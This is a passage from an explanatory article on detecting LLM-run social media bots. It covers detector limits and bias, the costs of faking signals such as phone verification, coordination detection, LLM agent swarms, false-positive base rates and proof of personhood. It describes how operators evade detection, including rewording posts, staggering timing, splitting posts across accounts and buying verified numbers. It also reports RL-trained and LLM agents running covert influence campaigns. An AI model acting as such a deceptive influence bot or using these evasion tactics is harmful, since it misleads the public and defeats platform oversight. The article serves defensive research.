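Chakraborty and colleagues' second theorem covers dependent posts, and they conclude that detection remains possible at any TV above zero. But they assume that the posts fall into separate groups, such as topics, that are independent of each other. The larger the groups, the more posts a detector needs. If everything an account writes belongs to one group, each new post also raises the number needed, and the detector may never have enough.

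Averaging can also make a detector more confident in a mistake. Schnell describes an experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues, who gave seven AI-text detectors 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated, apparently because the wording was predictable. Someone who always writes predictably would get high scores on post after post, and more posts would make the person look more like a bot. (Detectors developed for one particular writing exam showed no such bias, so better training data can prevent it.)

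### What each side assumes

The pessimistic argument assumes that the total variation distance (TV) will keep shrinking and that the detector has access to only a little of each account. The optimistic argument requires posts that are close to independent, along with three further conditions.

First, the difference has to be stable. If an operator switches between two models, one whose posts score slightly higher than people's and one whose posts score slightly lower, the average score over many posts may look human. A detector that examined the spread of the scores might still detect the switching.

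Second, the best possible detector has the exact probability that each post came from a bot or a person, which real detectors have to estimate from examples. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) notes that developers can sample as much text as they like from an AI system, but don't know how a particular individual writes. Developers of bot detectors often don't know which AI system the operator uses either. Schnell adds that there is no single distribution of human writing, so a detector that separates bots from one group of people may fail with another.

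Third, detection depends on accounts lasting long enough to produce the evidence. If the operator in the example divides 100 posts among 20 accounts, each account has only five posts, and the AUC per account falls from 0.92 to 0.62 even if the posts are independent. The campaigns that La Gatta and colleagues studied could also spread their posts across accounts to some extent. Each began with five active bots and kept 15 accounts in reserve to replace those that the platform suspended.

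A replacement account starts with no followers, which may be enough to make it look suspicious. The platform can also examine the whole campaign, which *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) treats as a separate level of detection from accounts and content. If the platform can work out which accounts belong together, it can pool the posts of the 20 accounts and recover the original 100.

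### Imitation and purpose

Perfect imitation may prevent bots from achieving what their operators want. Suppose 1% of people's posts on a platform support some policy. If bots' posts had the same distribution, 1% of them would support it too, and adding a million bots would leave the overall share at 1%. To raise that share, the bots have to support the policy more often than people do.

The size of that difference sets a minimum for TV. Suppose a bot promotes a certain website in 5% of its posts, while people mention it in 0.1% of theirs. However well the bot writes, TV is at least 0.049 for a single post. Over 100 independent posts, 99.4% of bots and 9.5% of people would mention the website at least once, so TV would be at least about 0.90. But the detector's designers would have to know which website to look for. And if 9% of accounts were bots and the detector flagged every account that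 mentioned the website, about half of the flagged accounts would belong to people.

More human-like writing doesn't remove this difference. In *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text*, Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026) prove that, under strong assumptions, repeated rewriting can make machine text converge to a person's way of writing, though more slowly under stricter quality limits. The rewriting keeps the content fixed, so the posts would still promote the website.

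An operator's aims also affect what an account does. *Do Bots Do It Better?* (Polychronis and Kogan, 2025) found that in state-sponsored campaigns, an account's success depended most on its balance between amplifying other people's posts and producing its own. An operator who changed that balance to avoid detection might therefore lose influence. *Beyond content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) tries to identify malicious accounts from their sequences of decisions, without relying on what they write.

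Experiments with trained bots suggest that influence and concealment often conflict, though not always. The bots in La Gatta and colleagues' data earned rewards for gaining followers and changing users' opinions, and lost rewards when the platform suspended them. *Reinforcement-Learning Based Covert Social Influence Operations* (2025), which introduced these bots, reports that they successfully balanced influence against the risk of discovery. In Jin and Liao's simulations without the profile editor, bots that also had to gain influence survived BotRGCN's checks far less often than bots that only had to survive, but somewhat more often when their targets were preselected.

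The conflict is also weaker if an operator imitates people who already want what the operator wants. A bot that behaves like a committed supporter of the policy differs from the average user but may be indistinguishable from other supporters. The campaign then exaggerates how many supporters there are, and a detector can't catch the bots without also flagging real people for their opinions.

A bot could also get around it by behaving like an ordinary person for a year and starting to promote the policy a week before a vote. A detector might find nothing suspicious during that year, but the bot wouldn't be shifting opinion either. Once it began promoting the policy, the platform would have only a week of unusual posts to work with.

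## What can detection rely on if an account's behaviour and text can be imitated?

Detection can rely on signals that are expensive to fake. A language model can rewrite an account's posts for almost nothing, but it can't make strangers reply to the account or supply a thousand phones. Operators can pay to get around most of these obstacles, so a signal's value depends largely on how much it costs to fake.

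| Signal | What an operator must do to fake it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Text and profile fields | Generate or edit them | Anyone |
| Follower count and account age | Buy them, or wait | Anyone |
| Position in the network | Get other users to respond | Anyone with enough of the platform's data |
| Device, address and timing records | Obtain separate phones, SIM cards and connections | Mostly the platform alone |

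### What each signal costs to fake

Text is easy to fake, and profile fields are even easier to change, but text still exposes careless operators. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) used a language model to imitate 100 real channels on the messaging platform Telegram, giving it examples of each channel's posts. A simple classifier using short runs of characters distinguished the imitations from real posts with an AUC of 0.96. Part of that came from changing topics, since the same method separated older real posts from newer ones with an AUC of 0.66. An operator who trains a model on real posts can remove much of the difference, as the experiment with GPT-4o and 2,000 tweets showed.

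It takes time to build up an account's followers and age honestly, which is partly why they help detectors. But both can be bought. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a wholesaler that sells TikTok accounts with 1,000 followers, and Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reports that buyers can get old Reddit accounts, as well as upvotes for two cents each.

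Platforms often fail to remove even very cheap fakes. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) bought fake engagement and checked how much of it survived. According to PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*, about 252 euros bought over 100,000 units of engagement from more than 30,000 accounts. Four weeks later, the Russian network VKontakte had removed 96% of the accounts, X 82%, YouTube and Bluesky 55% each, Facebook 39% and Instagram 22%. Sellers who charge a quarter of a cent per unit are unlikely to have trained a generator against a detector.

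An account's position in the network is harder to fake, because a bot can follow anyone but can't make people follow or answer it. The bots in BotSim stood out partly because no humans replied to them. An operator can have bots follow each other, but that creates a dense cluster that a detector can look for. Winning over real users is better cover. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis added campaign channels to a simulated Telegram and gave each a few followers, ordinary simulated channels published between 24 and 50 posts in a week that restated the campaign's claims. Those ordinary channels then made up roughly a tenth to a sixth of the detector's false alarms. (All the channels ran on a language model, which may be easier to persuade than people are.)

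The last group of signals involves hardware. Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone, and a market now exists for receiving these codes in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that the average price per verification in the year to July 2025 was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules.

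Platforms can also recognise many of the virtual phone numbers that sellers use, because the numbers carry data about the company that issued them. When the researchers tried to verify fake US accounts on Facebook, one supplier's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%, largely because of the difference between virtual and physical SIM cards. Some platforms ban an internet address after a failed registration, so sellers route traffic through mobile networks to disguise where it comes from. Reddit treats very fast posting as a sign of automation, according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*, but timing is easier to fake than hardware because a bot can post more slowly.

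A determined operator can afford even the expensive signals. A thousand verifications would cost about $100 at the UK price and $4,930 at the Japanese price, which might deter a small-time spammer but not a government.

### Looking for accounts that act together

An operator who needs hundreds of accounts also has to keep them from resembling each other. Coordination detectors, like the group detectors that researchers began designing in 2012–13, look for accounts that are unusually similar. But as Yang and colleagues point out in their 2024 chapter, humans run some coordinated accounts, so a positive result doesn't prove that any of the accounts is a bot.

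Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured the tie between two channels, i and j, as

w = c / √(n_i × n_j)

where c is the number of matching pairs of posts and n_i and n_j are the numbers of original posts. Two news channels with 1,000 posts each and 50 matches have a tie of 0.05. Two campaign channels with 100 posts each and 20 matches have a tie of 0.20. Without the division, the news channels would look more suspicious, simply because they post more about the same events. Each channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties.

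They tested this on real messages from up to 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran in 2025. Into these data they inserted groups of 5, 10 or 20 synthetic channels. Each posted ten ordinary messages a day in the style of a real channel, plus one or four that promoted an invented story. These are the AUCs for separating campaign channels from real ones:

| What counts as a match | Campaign that is easy to catch | Campaign that is harder to catch |
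|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts: 1.00 | Reworded posts: 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting at the same time | Within five minutes: 0.95–0.97 | Spread over six hours: 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar words | Distinctive names: 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims: 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day: 1.00 | One a day: 0.87–0.94 |

A language model makes it effortless to reword posts and stagger their timing, so the two oldest detection methods offer little protection. Comparing the meaning of posts worked much better, and found every campaign that posted four times a day, including those written half in Russian and half in English.

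The quiet campaigns were harder to detect. The ten highest-scoring channels included an average of one campaign channel in one test and 0.3 in the other, despite AUCs of 0.87 and 0.94. Some real channels resembled each other more than the campaign channels did. Only one of a campaign channel's eleven posts promoted the story, compared with four of fourteen in the loud campaigns. The detector therefore still limited the operator, who had to give up three-quarters of the promotional posts to escape it. Using more channels could make up the loss, but the quiet tests used only ten.

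When the detector caught 80% of the harder quiet campaign, it also flagged 16.6% of the real channels. It flagged 30% of channels in the "alternative geopolitics" group, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Which groups were flagged most depended on the method. The one based on similar words flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels during the Iran–Israel war, though there were only eight. Channels that relay the same news agencies naturally look alike. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) makes the same point about individual users, who often come to behave alike without any plan.

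### Swarms of language-model agents

The campaigns in that experiment followed a fixed schedule. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) are concerned about groups that adapt. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, respond to feedback in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. They expect varied posting rhythms and local slang to defeat detectors that look for suspicious similarity. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) finds that the components are emerging, but that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used.

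*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which ten campaign agents behaved conspicuously among 40 that played ordinary users. The campaign agents had to promote a candidate and a hashtag, with no instructions on how to coordinate. In some runs they knew only the goal, in others they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third set they discussed strategy every five steps.

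| | Goal only | Know teammates | Discuss strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reposts that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

A list of teammates was enough to produce nearly as much coordination as open discussion. The coordination also left clear traces, which should make the group easy to find. But Orlando and colleagues didn't run a detector against the agents or ask them to hide, and a shared hashtag makes posts similar even without coordination. The results therefore show what agents do by default, and an operator could instruct them to hide.

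Coordination can also be hard to detect in a simulation because the ordinary accounts are too alike. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis moved their campaigns into the fully simulated Telegram, the detector that compared the meanings of posts fell from an AUC of 1.00 to about 0.6 on a campaign of reworded posts. The ordinary channels, all written by one language model in response to the same news, had coordination scores about 40 times higher than real channels do, so they looked like part of a campaign too.

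Schroeder and colleagues want researchers to test detectors against simulated swarms, but such a test can mislead unless the simulated public is as varied as the real one. Real detection could also get harder if many ordinary people start writing their posts with the same few models, because those posts will become more alike and campaigns will be harder to pick out.

### Why most flagged accounts can belong to people

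Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 2%, or 20,000, are bots. Its detector has 95% recall and wrongly flags 5% of the 980,000 people. Now suppose a new generator cuts recall to 48% and changes nothing else. (This is a hypothetical fall in recall, unlike the 48% accuracy that Shukla and colleagues reported on a different task.)

| | 95% recall | 48% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Bots flagged | 19,000 | 9,600 |
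| People flagged | 49,000 | 49,000 |
| Share of flagged accounts that are bots | 28% | 16% |
| Bots missed | 1,000 | 10,400 |

Automatic bans would be indefensible with either detector. With the better detector, the platform would ban about 2.6 people for every bot, and with the weakened one about 5.1. The generator makes the ratio worse, but most of the harm would occur without it, because people outnumber bots by 49 to 1. For nine in ten banned accounts to be bots, the better detector could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of people. The errors would probably also concentrate in particular communities, as they did on Telegram.

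Trokhymovych and colleagues say nobody should use their detectors for automatic bans and a person should review any punishment. Review helps only if the reviewer has better evidence than the detector. In the experiment Cresci describes, experienced users recognised only 24% of newer bots, so reviewers who judged 68,000 cases by reading profiles would make many new mistakes.

A platform could instead ask each flagged account to pass a test. Suppose 98% of people and 10% of bots pass. With the better detector, the platform would restrict 17,100 bots and 980 people, so about 95% of restricted accounts would be bots. If operators got half their flagged bots through the test, the platform would restrict 9,500 bots and still 980 people. The test makes a mediocre detector usable, but it can't stop bots that the detector never flags, which at 48% recall are more than half of all bots.

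### Proof of personhood

Reddit adopted roughly this arrangement in March 2026. Permitted bots carry an "[App]" label, and suspicious accounts may have to show that a person is behind them. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the first methods were Face ID and passkeys, which are login keys that a user unlocks on a phone or computer. Accounts that fail may face restrictions. In November 2026, Novaknown was still criticising Reddit for checking only accounts it already suspected. Reddit relies on automated filters for much of its everyday detection. The updated systems stop about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, according to Hutchinson's *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (2026).

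These checks are a weak form of proof of personhood, a credential that shows there is a human behind an account without revealing who it is. A stronger form would also show that the same human isn't behind many other accounts. Reddit concedes that a passkey proves only that "a human probably did something", so one person could verify many accounts.

World ID aims for the stronger form by scanning a person's iris. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World ID added or expanded integrations with Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder, Okta and Shopify in April, but that the company has struggled to attract everyday users. Tinder users who complete the scan get a badge, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), Reddit was considering World ID in March, and its chief operating officer, Jen Wong, has since suggested that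 some proof of this kind may become inevitable. Government ID is Reddit's least preferred option, which it uses where the law requires, as in the UK and Australia.

Such credentials don't depend on what an account does, so a bot that writes and behaves exactly like a person still needs a person's credential. If each person could have only one, someone who wanted to run a botnet the size of Fox8 would have to recruit, deceive or rob 1,140 people. The price differences between countries suggest that identity requirements make accounts more expensive, but they don't show that Japan or Australia has fewer bots as a result.

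Identity checks raise objections about both safety and effectiveness. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online lack identification, that biometrics threaten privacy and that dissidents and whistleblowers may depend on anonymity. Attackers can also hijack verified accounts. The TikTok wholesaler that DomainTools found advertises accounts that have apparently passed China's real-name check, so even a national ID system hasn't ended the trade in accounts.

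A credential also doesn't show who writes the posts, since its owner can verify an account and then hand it to a program. Reddit accepts that people will post AI-written text and for now only wants a real person behind each account. Someone could therefore be paid to verify an account and never read what it publishes. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting verified users post anonymously, repeating the check periodically and charging small subscription fees. Repeated checks would make hijacked accounts less useful, but a willing accomplice could keep passing them.

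Governments can also restrict the supply of phone numbers. In April 2025 the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms. After Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of others, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers but kept offering numbers from other countries. X takes the milder measure of showing an account's country of origin, but many sellers offer to disguise it.

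### What outside researchers can see

Researchers outside the platforms mostly work with the signals that are easiest to fake, and they have lost access to some of those. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data in 2023, which led researchers to cancel or suspend many projects, including studies of bots. It had earlier stopped supplying a location setting that was useful for detection. Yang and colleagues saw a possible remedy in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to give researchers data, but in early 2024 they were unsure whether this would work in practice.

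Reddit began charging for large-scale access in July 2023. Posts by the bots that Sun and colleagues tracked, most of which were open and useful, fell almost to zero and then partly recovered, though the number of active bots had been declining since early 2022. Sun and colleagues used an archived copy of Reddit. Trokhymovych and colleagues used Reddit posts from no later than 2018 and exported their Telegram data by hand. In August 2026 Reddit was also restricting what people could see without logging in (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*).

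Because of these restrictions, almost every generator described so far was tested against a detector built on public data, so its success is weak evidence that it would evade a platform that also checks devices and addresses. Outsiders can't easily test a platform's own detector either. Studies often treat suspended accounts as the known bots, but the platform had already caught those. Researchers can avoid this problem by buying fake engagement, since they then know which accounts are fake, but this tests only the kind of account that is for sale.

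Platforms also have a reason not to search thoroughly for fake accounts, since these accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want regulators to require constant monitoring for coordination, audited figures on bot traffic and protected data access for researchers. They acknowledge that governments could abuse such powers to punish platforms selectively.

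### Retrain the detector or verify the user?

Trokhymovych and colleagues favour continual retraining, to keep up with better language models. The best argument for this approach is that it requires nothing of ordinary users, while each update can force operators to change models, post less often or abandon accounts they have spent months building. Schroeder and colleagues likewise think detection can raise an attacker's costs but can't stop every attack. Retraining can be worthwhile without stopping bots permanently, but it needs correctly labelled examples of new ones.

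Retraining a detector on more data can't expose a perfect imitation. The best argument for verification is that a credential gives the platform a signal that a bot can't produce by improving its imitation. This argument is strongest for credentials that limit each person to one account, but those also carry the greatest privacy risks and have the fewest willing users.

For now, replacing detection with verification would mean checking everyone, including people who can't or won't prove who they are. Checking only some accounts would be more proportionate, and the results could also help retrain the detector. An account that fails a check is probably a bot and can serve as a training example, at least if the platform corrects for people who refuse. But if the platform checks only the accounts the detector already flags, it will learn little about the bots the detector misses. Checking a small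 random sample of other accounts as well would show roughly how many bots are being missed.
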